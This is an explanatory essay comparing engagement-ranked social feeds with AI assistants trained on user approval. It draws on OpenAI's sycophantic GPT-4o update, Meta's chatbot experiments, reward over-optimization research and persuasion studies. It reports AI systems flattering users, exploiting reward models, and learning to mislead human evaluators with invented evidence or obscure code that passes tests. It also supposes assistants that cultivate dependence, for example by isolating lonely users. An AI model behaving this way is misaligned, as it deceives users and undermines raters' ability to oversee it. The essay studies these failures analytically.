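In a final check, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers were uneasy about the model's tone. However, three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and managers gave the numbers more weight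 than the staff's concerns.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model's flattery was absurd. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

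The rollback brought back GG, a version from late March that Altman also counted among the updates that were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was the default again while ChatGPT kept validating some users through the spring and summer. The newspaper found that people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in that period.

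Thumbs-up ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, according to the newspaper, but the company also mentioned changes to memory and the use of fresher data in its own account. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said were the update's hidden instructions, including one to "match the user's vibe". If they were genuine, some of the flattery may have come from that instruction rather than from training. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the outer loop than about the new reward, because the A/B test results counted in HH's favour whatever made it sycophantic.

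OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It missed that HH had also done well on daily returns, which are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. A test lasting several months might have exposed the problem if people had tired of the praise or suffered from bad advice, but staff judgement and public complaints exposed it sooner. OpenAI's later account was more useful because it committed the company to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

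The pressure for retention returned a few months later. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when it still had a small but devoted following. Fortune (2026) put its daily users at about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people.

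*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the training side under the name "local user preference optimization". The report followed a "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025. He wanted the company to pause side projects such as its Sora video generator for eight weeks and put ChatGPT's mass popularity first. Optimizing for each user's immediate preferences while judging the product by its popularity would combine the two loops that produced HH, although OpenAI had by then begun adding tests for sycophancy.

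### What Meta found when it trained on users' reactions

OpenAI has not published the numbers behind HH, but Meta has published experiments on its own chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI assistant partly on the heart emoji, which users attach to only about one response in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. People who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after adjusting for how much they had used the assistant on that day. A company can therefore bring retention into the inner loop by choosing which reaction to reward. However, the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, because people who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back.

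The team trained three otherwise identical models with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts and compared them in an A/B test. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and cut the helpfulness score by about 4%, while a weight of 0.3 raised hearts by 28% and cut helpfulness by about 16%. Responses became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship.

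*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also reports that the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the larger weight, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the more heavily trained one sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This supports the reassuring argument, since a system trained to maximize time spent would not keep ending conversations.

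Meta pursued engagement much more directly in the chatbots that *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes. Users create these characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and company. The results may not carry over to assistants that people use for work, where an engaging but inaccurate response has little value.

In the inner loop for these characters, the developers take part of a real conversation, keep it fixed and train the model only on its next reply. Most of the reward comes from another model that predicts how human raters would rank replies by how engaging they are. The outer loop is a seven-day A/B test with two measures. Breadth is the average share of periods during the test in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who were active at all. If the periods are days and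 people typically chat on two days a week, an 8.8% gain in breadth means about one extra day every six weeks.

Seven of the eight versions released between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025 improved on the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The table shows three versions for which Nie and colleagues discuss both measures.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
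|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Meta thus raised engagement over a week without training a model on a week of behaviour. This was partly because raters rewarded engaging replies, but the company also used A/B tests to choose its training methods. In one test, conversations from the latest version made better training material than older ones, raising depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Training on these conversations lets habits carry over between versions, since each model learns from text that its predecessor helped to write. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number in a reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. This happened because the model was copying the style of earlier messages, which allowed a habit to grow without being rewarded.

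Some of the added engagement surely came from better chatbots. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and later versions refused fewer harmless requests. But Nie and colleagues do not report whether users were glad they spent the extra time. As in the model of moreish feeds, longer or more frequent visits could mean the characters had become more worthwhile or just harder to leave.

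Version 12 is an example of over-optimization. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had become good at getting high scores from one reward model, and it used far more emoji, but users engaged less. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

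In this case the outer loop protected users from over-optimization in the inner loop, whereas in OpenAI's case it helped to choose the sycophantic version. The two results are consistent because an A/B test on return visits can catch over-optimization that bores or irritates people, but not a fault that they enjoy.

Nie and colleagues also found several biases in thumbs-up data:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows, which makes long answers look better than questions.
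- They tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when flattering farewells are common, so a reward model learns to value the flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore do well by recognizing the type of conversation without judging the reply.
- Satisfaction with earlier replies also affects the score of the latest one.

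The team decided that these signals were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. It used two of them only to help select example replies for the model to copy: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes. The second is a measure of engagement, which shows that a chatbot's developer can use engagement and approval together.

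### What training on whole conversations would change

Developers could also reward an assistant for how an entire conversation goes. A response would then earn credit for its effect on later messages, and the assistant could learn to accept slightly less approval now to get more later. Whether this helps users depends on how the developer scores the conversation.

The table reuses the leaking tap example and adds one in which a user asks for a running plan but forgets to mention a bad knee. The assistant can write a generic plan immediately or ask about injuries first. All the scores are invented.

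| Request | What the assistant does | First response | Sum of all responses | Last response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking tap | Gives the complete answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leaking tap | Gives half, then answers two more questions | 6 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 6 |
| Running plan | Writes a generic plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Running plan | Asks about injuries, then writes a plan | 4 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 9 |

Scoring only the first response gives the right result for the tap but the wrong one for the running plan. The error with the running plan is the bias against clarifying questions that Nie and colleagues found in practice. Adding up the scores fixes it but favours dragging out the tap repair, because each extra exchange adds points. Scoring the last response gives the right result in both cases. It would still reward an assistant that ended with flattery, so a developer would do better to check whether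 the tap had stopped leaking.

If an assistant were scored on whether the user returned the next day, training would directly reward it for building habits in users. It would be rewarded for leaving a story unfinished, and might be rewarded for encouraging a lonely user to confide only in it. A more capable assistant would learn such tactics more easily, because it could carry out plans over many messages and adjust them to the user's replies. Russell had a similar fear about feeds.

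A fixed collection of conversations is not enough for this kind of training, because the assistant's reply can change what the user says next. The developer must either experiment on real people or simulate them, and an assistant can learn to exploit the quirks of a simulated user. Return visits are also hard to trace to any one response. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts, although they name retention as a possible future target. Nie and colleagues list better training over several messages among the problems they have not yet solved.

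### How the company earns its money

What a company measures in the outer loop depends partly on how it makes money. Social media companies get most of their revenue from advertising, and they can show more advertisements when people spend more time on the app. AI companies have a wider range of customers.

OpenAI set out its rules for advertisements in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January. It promised that advertisements would not affect answers and also pledged, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Reece (2026) quoted the pledge on his blog and doubted that any company could earn money from advertisements without wanting to show more of them. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2026) also thought this pledge would be harder to keep than the promises about answers and privacy.

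OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly since tests began in the United States in February. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads increases its market presence in 44 countries* then announced the appointment of a reseller to sell advertisements to businesses in those countries. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see advertisements, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*, but they are the great majority of users.

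In August, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about 2.5% of its total revenue according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in April to expect $2.5 billion from advertising this year and $100 billion by the end of the decade. Most of that growth would probably have to come from more conversations. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) describes a forecast that the number of commercial chats will rise about eightfold by 2030, while the share of all chats with advertisements will rise only from 20% to 28%.

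OpenAI keeps the two systems apart. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, from December 2026, explains that a separate language model reads the conversation, looks for a useful ad and only then factors in its value to the advertiser. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for ads, said that the company does not use them to keep people on ChatGPT longer. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or other results, so a long conversation with no relevant product to advertise earns OpenAI little. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust.

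This separation keeps advertisers from influencing the answers, but the value of returning users can still influence which model OpenAI releases. Before ChatGPT had advertisements, an extra question from someone on the free plan used computing power and earned OpenAI nothing directly. Now it may bring in money. A company could also fully keep the pledge about time spent and still release whichever version brings the most people back each day. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

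Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI when the tests began, does not expect the company's rules to last. In *Former OpenAI researcher quits as firm explores advertising like Facebook*, she recalls that Facebook promised users control over their data and votes on its policies, then abandoned these commitments under pressure from advertising. She accepts that advertisements can pay for wide access to AI but thinks they give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own principles. Facebook's example shows that companies can abandon such promises, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken this one.

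Subscriptions remove the link between conversations and advertisements, but the company still has a strong interest in retention. Each extra question from someone on a fixed monthly fee costs the company more, so it has no reason to prolong conversations, only to make cancelling feel like a loss. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that keeping subscribers remained a challenge for OpenAI in April. The HH episode took place nine months before the company announced its advertising rules, so removing advertisements would not by itself remove the incentive to flatter.

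Business customers probably provide the best incentives. An employer pays for finished work, can compare suppliers and cares little whether staff feel attached to the software. Anthropic, which keeps advertisements out of its assistant Claude, is popular with business customers. By August 2026 its annualized revenue was over $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). A company can therefore earn more than OpenAI without advertisements. The incentives are still imperfect, because suppliers that charge by usage earn more from long-winded work, and a manager may prefer a report that supports a decision already made.

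Regulation may limit how companies use retention. On 31 August 2026, the European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large online platform under its Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot with that status. Mint reports that OpenAI had four months to comply with extra duties, including identifying and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

### When the short horizon protects users

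Rewarding single responses protects users from tactics that lower approval now for a later gain, such as half-answers, needless cliffhangers and gradually isolating someone from friends. This protection becomes more valuable as assistants get better at planning, because training that rewarded users' later behaviour could then reinforce more of these tactics.

Choosing models by retention offers no protection against behaviour that both pleases people immediately and brings them back. Flattery can do both, and then the two loops reinforce each other. In this respect, approval may be a worse signal than clicks. A misleading headline gets clicks but disappoints readers, so a company that tracks retention has a reason to demote it. But a user who enjoys being told that his business plan is brilliant may return for more help.

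The protection therefore depends on how the company uses its A/B tests. It is strongest when the company treats retention only as a warning that something has annoyed people, as with version 12, and when separate tests of accuracy and sycophancy can block a release. If the company releases the version with the most returning users by default, the protection is at its weakest.

A high return rate is poor evidence that an assistant is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. To find out whether an assistant helps people, a company could ask those in its A/B tests some weeks later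 how the advice had turned out, and wait for their answers before choosing a model.

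## Choosing existing posts and writing new responses

A feed can only rank posts that people have already written. If every post on a subject is poor, the top one will be poor too. An assistant writes its own responses, and training pushes them towards whatever raters like. An assistant therefore has more scope than a feed to help or mislead users.

### How creators adapt to a ranking

The supply of posts changes as creators learn what ranks well and make more of it. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score that gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept a high weight on comments, which probably favoured posts that started arguments. A former social media producer said Fox News had long posted divisive material because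 it drew comments.

Hostile posts are easy for creators to produce. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, which draws on 2.7 million observations from Facebook and Twitter, found that people consistently shared posts about the opposing political side more than posts about their own. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes a wave of creators posting rage-bait for money after X began to share advertising revenue with people who attracted millions of views from verified users. Mwanaspoti's *End of easy money as social media platforms tighten content rules* reports that X is replacing that scheme with rewards for original content.

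Whether this adaptation hurts users depends on what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by investing in both quality and tricks such as clickbait. In the model, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending posts at random. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers a more hopeful theoretical result, that creators have a reason to keep making an effort if exposure depends on how good a post turns out to be. But a ranking can also become less useful as creators learn what it rewards. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who spent 20 rounds adapting their documents to a language model that ranked them. Across six subject areas, the features that ranked well became a worse guide to quality, even though the ranking model never changed.

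A feed and its creators together therefore slowly produce whatever the ranking rewards. Creators have to guess what works, spend time on each post and write for many readers at once, and some of them care about their reputation or the truth. Training an assistant adjusts its text directly towards a higher score, without these constraints.

### The best of n drafts

The simplest way to optimize responses is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n drafts, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring draft. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected top score is about 1.54 for 10 drafts, 3.24 for 1,000, and 4.9 for a million. It grows slowly because it never exceeds √(2 ln n), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses.

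Feeds select just as strongly. X's software chooses from about 1,700 candidates, which on the same assumptions would put the top post about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The number of candidates therefore does not distinguish the two systems. Posts by many different people probably vary more than drafts by one model, so selection may have larger effects on a feed, both good and bad.

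Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts does not by itself make responses worse. Suppose that the score is the sum of quality and surface appeal, such as a confident tone, and that the two are independent and vary equally. On average, half of the gain in score from selection then comes from quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for bell curves: quality's share of the gain is its variance divided by the total variance. A developer who treated the whole gain as quality would overestimate the improvement, but users would still get better responses than without selection.

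The result changes if appeal conflicts with quality. For example, removing every caveat from medical advice can make it more pleasant to read but less accurate. The table compares appeal that is independent of quality with appeal that varies twice as much as quality and has a correlation of −0.75 with it. The figures show how far the winning draft's quality is from the average, in standard deviations.

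| Relation between appeal and quality | Drafts | Measured score | Quality | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Independent | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| In conflict | 10 | 2.18 | −0.54 | 2.72 |
| In conflict | 1,000 | 4.58 | −1.15 | 5.73 |

The measured scores are identical in both cases, so a developer looking only at them could not tell whether selection was helping or harming users. Conflict between appeal and quality does not by itself make selection harmful. If appeal varied only as much as quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would still be 1.15 above average in quality, even with a correlation of −0.75. Selection lowers quality only when the correlation times the ratio of appeal's spread to quality's spread is below −1.

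### Rare tricks and wide spreads

Selection can also go wrong when appeal has rare extreme values. Suppose that, in the independent case, one draft in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an invented statistic, that adds 10 points of appeal. A draft with the trick nearly always wins, but its quality is only average. The winner's average quality is 1.08 with 10 drafts, where the trick seldom appears, and 1.61 with 100. With 1,000 drafts it drops to 0.97, because 63% of the time at least one draft contains the trick.

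With many more drafts, several would contain this trick, and quality would again help to decide between them. This no longer holds if there are always rarer tricks that raise the score more, which is roughly what statisticians mean by a heavy-tailed distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, an assistant can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't rule this out, because an assistant needs to use a powerful enough trick only occasionally. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimization can keep raising quality without limit.

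Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This makes the most extreme failure less likely, at least for models like those. But they also thought the errors were probably not independent of quality, so the conflict in the table may be the more common problem.

A related difficulty arises when every answer is simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that wrong answers can win even if they score lower on average, as long as their scores vary more. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

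n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose that right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, they catch up at about 260 drafts. If it is 1.5, they catch up at about 7. A fluent assistant that sometimes argues brilliantly for a mistake could produce this kind of spread.

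Developers can in principle stop adding drafts before quality starts to fall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, once an extra draft stops helping, no later one will help either. However, finding that point requires a measure of quality other than the score, and the point may vary by type of request.

### What over-optimization looks like in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized responses against the smaller models and then checked what the large one thought of the results. Its score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n, the large model's score closely followed

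R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the responses have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to responses unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model keeps favouring length after it has stopped being useful. Errors with rare extreme values could also have caused the fall, but if the errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, quality would have kept rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment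 with a much larger model as the judge. They derived a law relating performance to the amount of preference data, which explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

These experiments cover only the gap between a reward model and its judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not cover the gap between what the judge prefers and what is good for the user. More data from the same raters would not close this second gap.

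### Why training goes further than selection

Best-of-n can return only responses that the original model would sometimes write. If a trick appears in one draft in a million, choosing from 1,000 drafts will find it for about one request in 1,000. Training doesn't have this limit. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can make a very unlikely behaviour common and reusable across many requests. For example, if raters reward a confident tone in answers about recipes, the assistant may also become more confident about medicine.

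This power can make responses better or worse, depending on which ones the reward model scores higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger number of drafts made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

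Shapira and colleagues also derive an exact rule for best-of-n. If U is the share of drafts whose scores a given draft matches or beats, the change in how often a trait appears equals n times the covariance between the trait and U^(n−1). For a draft at the 90th percentile, U^(n−1) is about 0.39 when n is 10 and practically zero when n is 1,000. When n is large, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on what the highest-scoring drafts have in common. A reward model can score honest answers higher on average and still promote flattery if the few responses it scores highest are flattering.

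### Responses that argue for their own approval

A ranking algorithm can put a post first, but it cannot add text explaining why readers should trust it. Creators can write persuasively, but they write for a general audience, before they know what a particular reader will ask. An AI assistant responds to a particular user's question and can include an argument for believing its answer, and training on human approval rewards the argument as well as the answer.

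In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes people worse judges. They trained small language models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, or to write a program. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one made for the task and one based on general human preferences. They lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which they chose because their evaluators tended to write simple tests.

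They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. They paid them more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how it affected the evaluators.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
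|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when they defended a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less.

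In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the story results. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which for 86% to 88% of the questions did not contain enough information to find the answer. This left the language model little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model little basis for recognizing a correct answer. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help.

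They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two set-ups, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. A tight limit on the length of programs may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

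Given the critique, the original figures are a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF teaches an assistant to mislead people. But the flawed set-up resembles real situations where neither the assistant nor the judge can establish the truth and only a good argument earns a reward. Even then, the assistant may not learn to mislead people. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think the risk is plausible for future models.

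### Answers that no post contains

The ability to write new responses also has a large benefit, which is that an assistant can answer questions no existing post covers. Narayanan lives in Princeton, New Jersey, which he considers too small to support an Instagram account about its restaurants. TikTok can find him the occasional Princeton video from accounts that mostly cover other things. But if he wanted a quiet restaurant for six people, one of whom can't eat nuts, probably no creator would have made a video about that. An assistant with access to menus and reviews could write him an answer.

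Writing many drafts also makes it more likely that at least one is right. If each draft has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 50 independent drafts have a 92% chance of including a solution. A reliable check can then pick it out. A feed can't show a solution that nobody has posted, however it ranks the posts.

### When raters can no longer check the work

Whether writing a response is better than choosing a post therefore depends on how much of the response's quality raters can see. Suppose again that appeal and quality vary equally, but now conflict only mildly, with a correlation of −0.3. The measured score is now appeal plus k times quality, where k is 1 if raters fully see differences in quality and 0 if they see none. The table shows the winning draft's quality compared with the average.

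| How much of quality raters see (k) | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.91 | +1.92 |
| 0.5 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.67 |

With equal spreads, selection starts to harm users once k falls below the size of the negative correlation. A mild conflict therefore hardly matters when raters can check an answer, but when they can't, choosing from more drafts makes the result worse. The same reasoning applies to a feed whose users cannot tell which posts are accurate. But an assistant can also make its faults harder to see, which lowers k further, and training can spread this behavior to all its responses.

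More capable assistants are likely to increase both the benefits and the risks of writing new responses. They can solve more problems that no existing post addresses, but they also take on more work that raters can't follow. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. However, they considered both too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Writing new responses is a clear advantage over ranking existing posts when people or software can check the work. When nobody can, it makes training on approval more dangerous than ranking by clicks, because the assistant can make a mistake and also give raters reasons to believe it.

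## Measured effects on what people believe

In studies mostly about politics, AI assistants change people's opinions more than feeds do in a single sitting. The difference over months is much less certain. Many people expect assistants to be far more persuasive than feeds because they can write an argument for one reader and answer that reader's objections, but training on approval mostly rewards agreeing with users rather than changing their minds.

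### What happens when researchers change a feed

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics change how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts. According to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, and Meta had no power to censor the findings. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of these users a feed in reverse chronological order. Their paper, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, compares these people with users who kept Meta's usual ranking.

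People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Over three months, the chronological feed did not significantly change their views on issues, their dislike of the other party or their knowledge of politics.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of ranking on beliefs. The chronological feed had its own faults, and Tech Policy Press concluded that such feeds may not improve social media. Ranking may also have influenced beliefs before the experiment began, so that switching it off came too late to undo the effect.

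Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by switching ranking on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed. The table shows how each switch changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

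| Answer | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All three changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

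Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because of the accounts people chose to follow. X's algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organizations 58% less often. People new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to their chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Switching ranking off doesn't undo these choices, and this may also explain Meta's null result. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and that could also account for the difference between the two columns.

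A narrower change had a measurable effect on hostility. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these features lower in some users' feeds and added such posts to other users' feeds.

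People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals roughly three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility. Both changes are similar in size to the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found over six months. Time on X and rates of likes and reposts did not change detectably, so a platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

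How a feed ranks posts can therefore shift opinions by a few points, even though X's published score does not reward such shifts.

### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by assistants. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults and covered 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

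The average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. People who talked to GPT-4.5 moved 10.5 points, while those who only read a 200-word argument by it moved 6.9. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made a model more persuasive. Instructing it to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain request to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

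Post-training, the extra training a model gets after it has learned to continue text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The most effective method was best-of-n sampling that chose replies for persuasiveness. A reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and the system sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts. On two open models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. It made the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

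Most of these methods worked by getting the model to make more factual claims. They also tended to make its claims less accurate, as the table shows.

| Change to the model | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing drafts by predicted persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
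| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

When the March 2025 version was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not explain its persuasiveness. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Combining the most persuasive options gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

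### Newer models and older rivals

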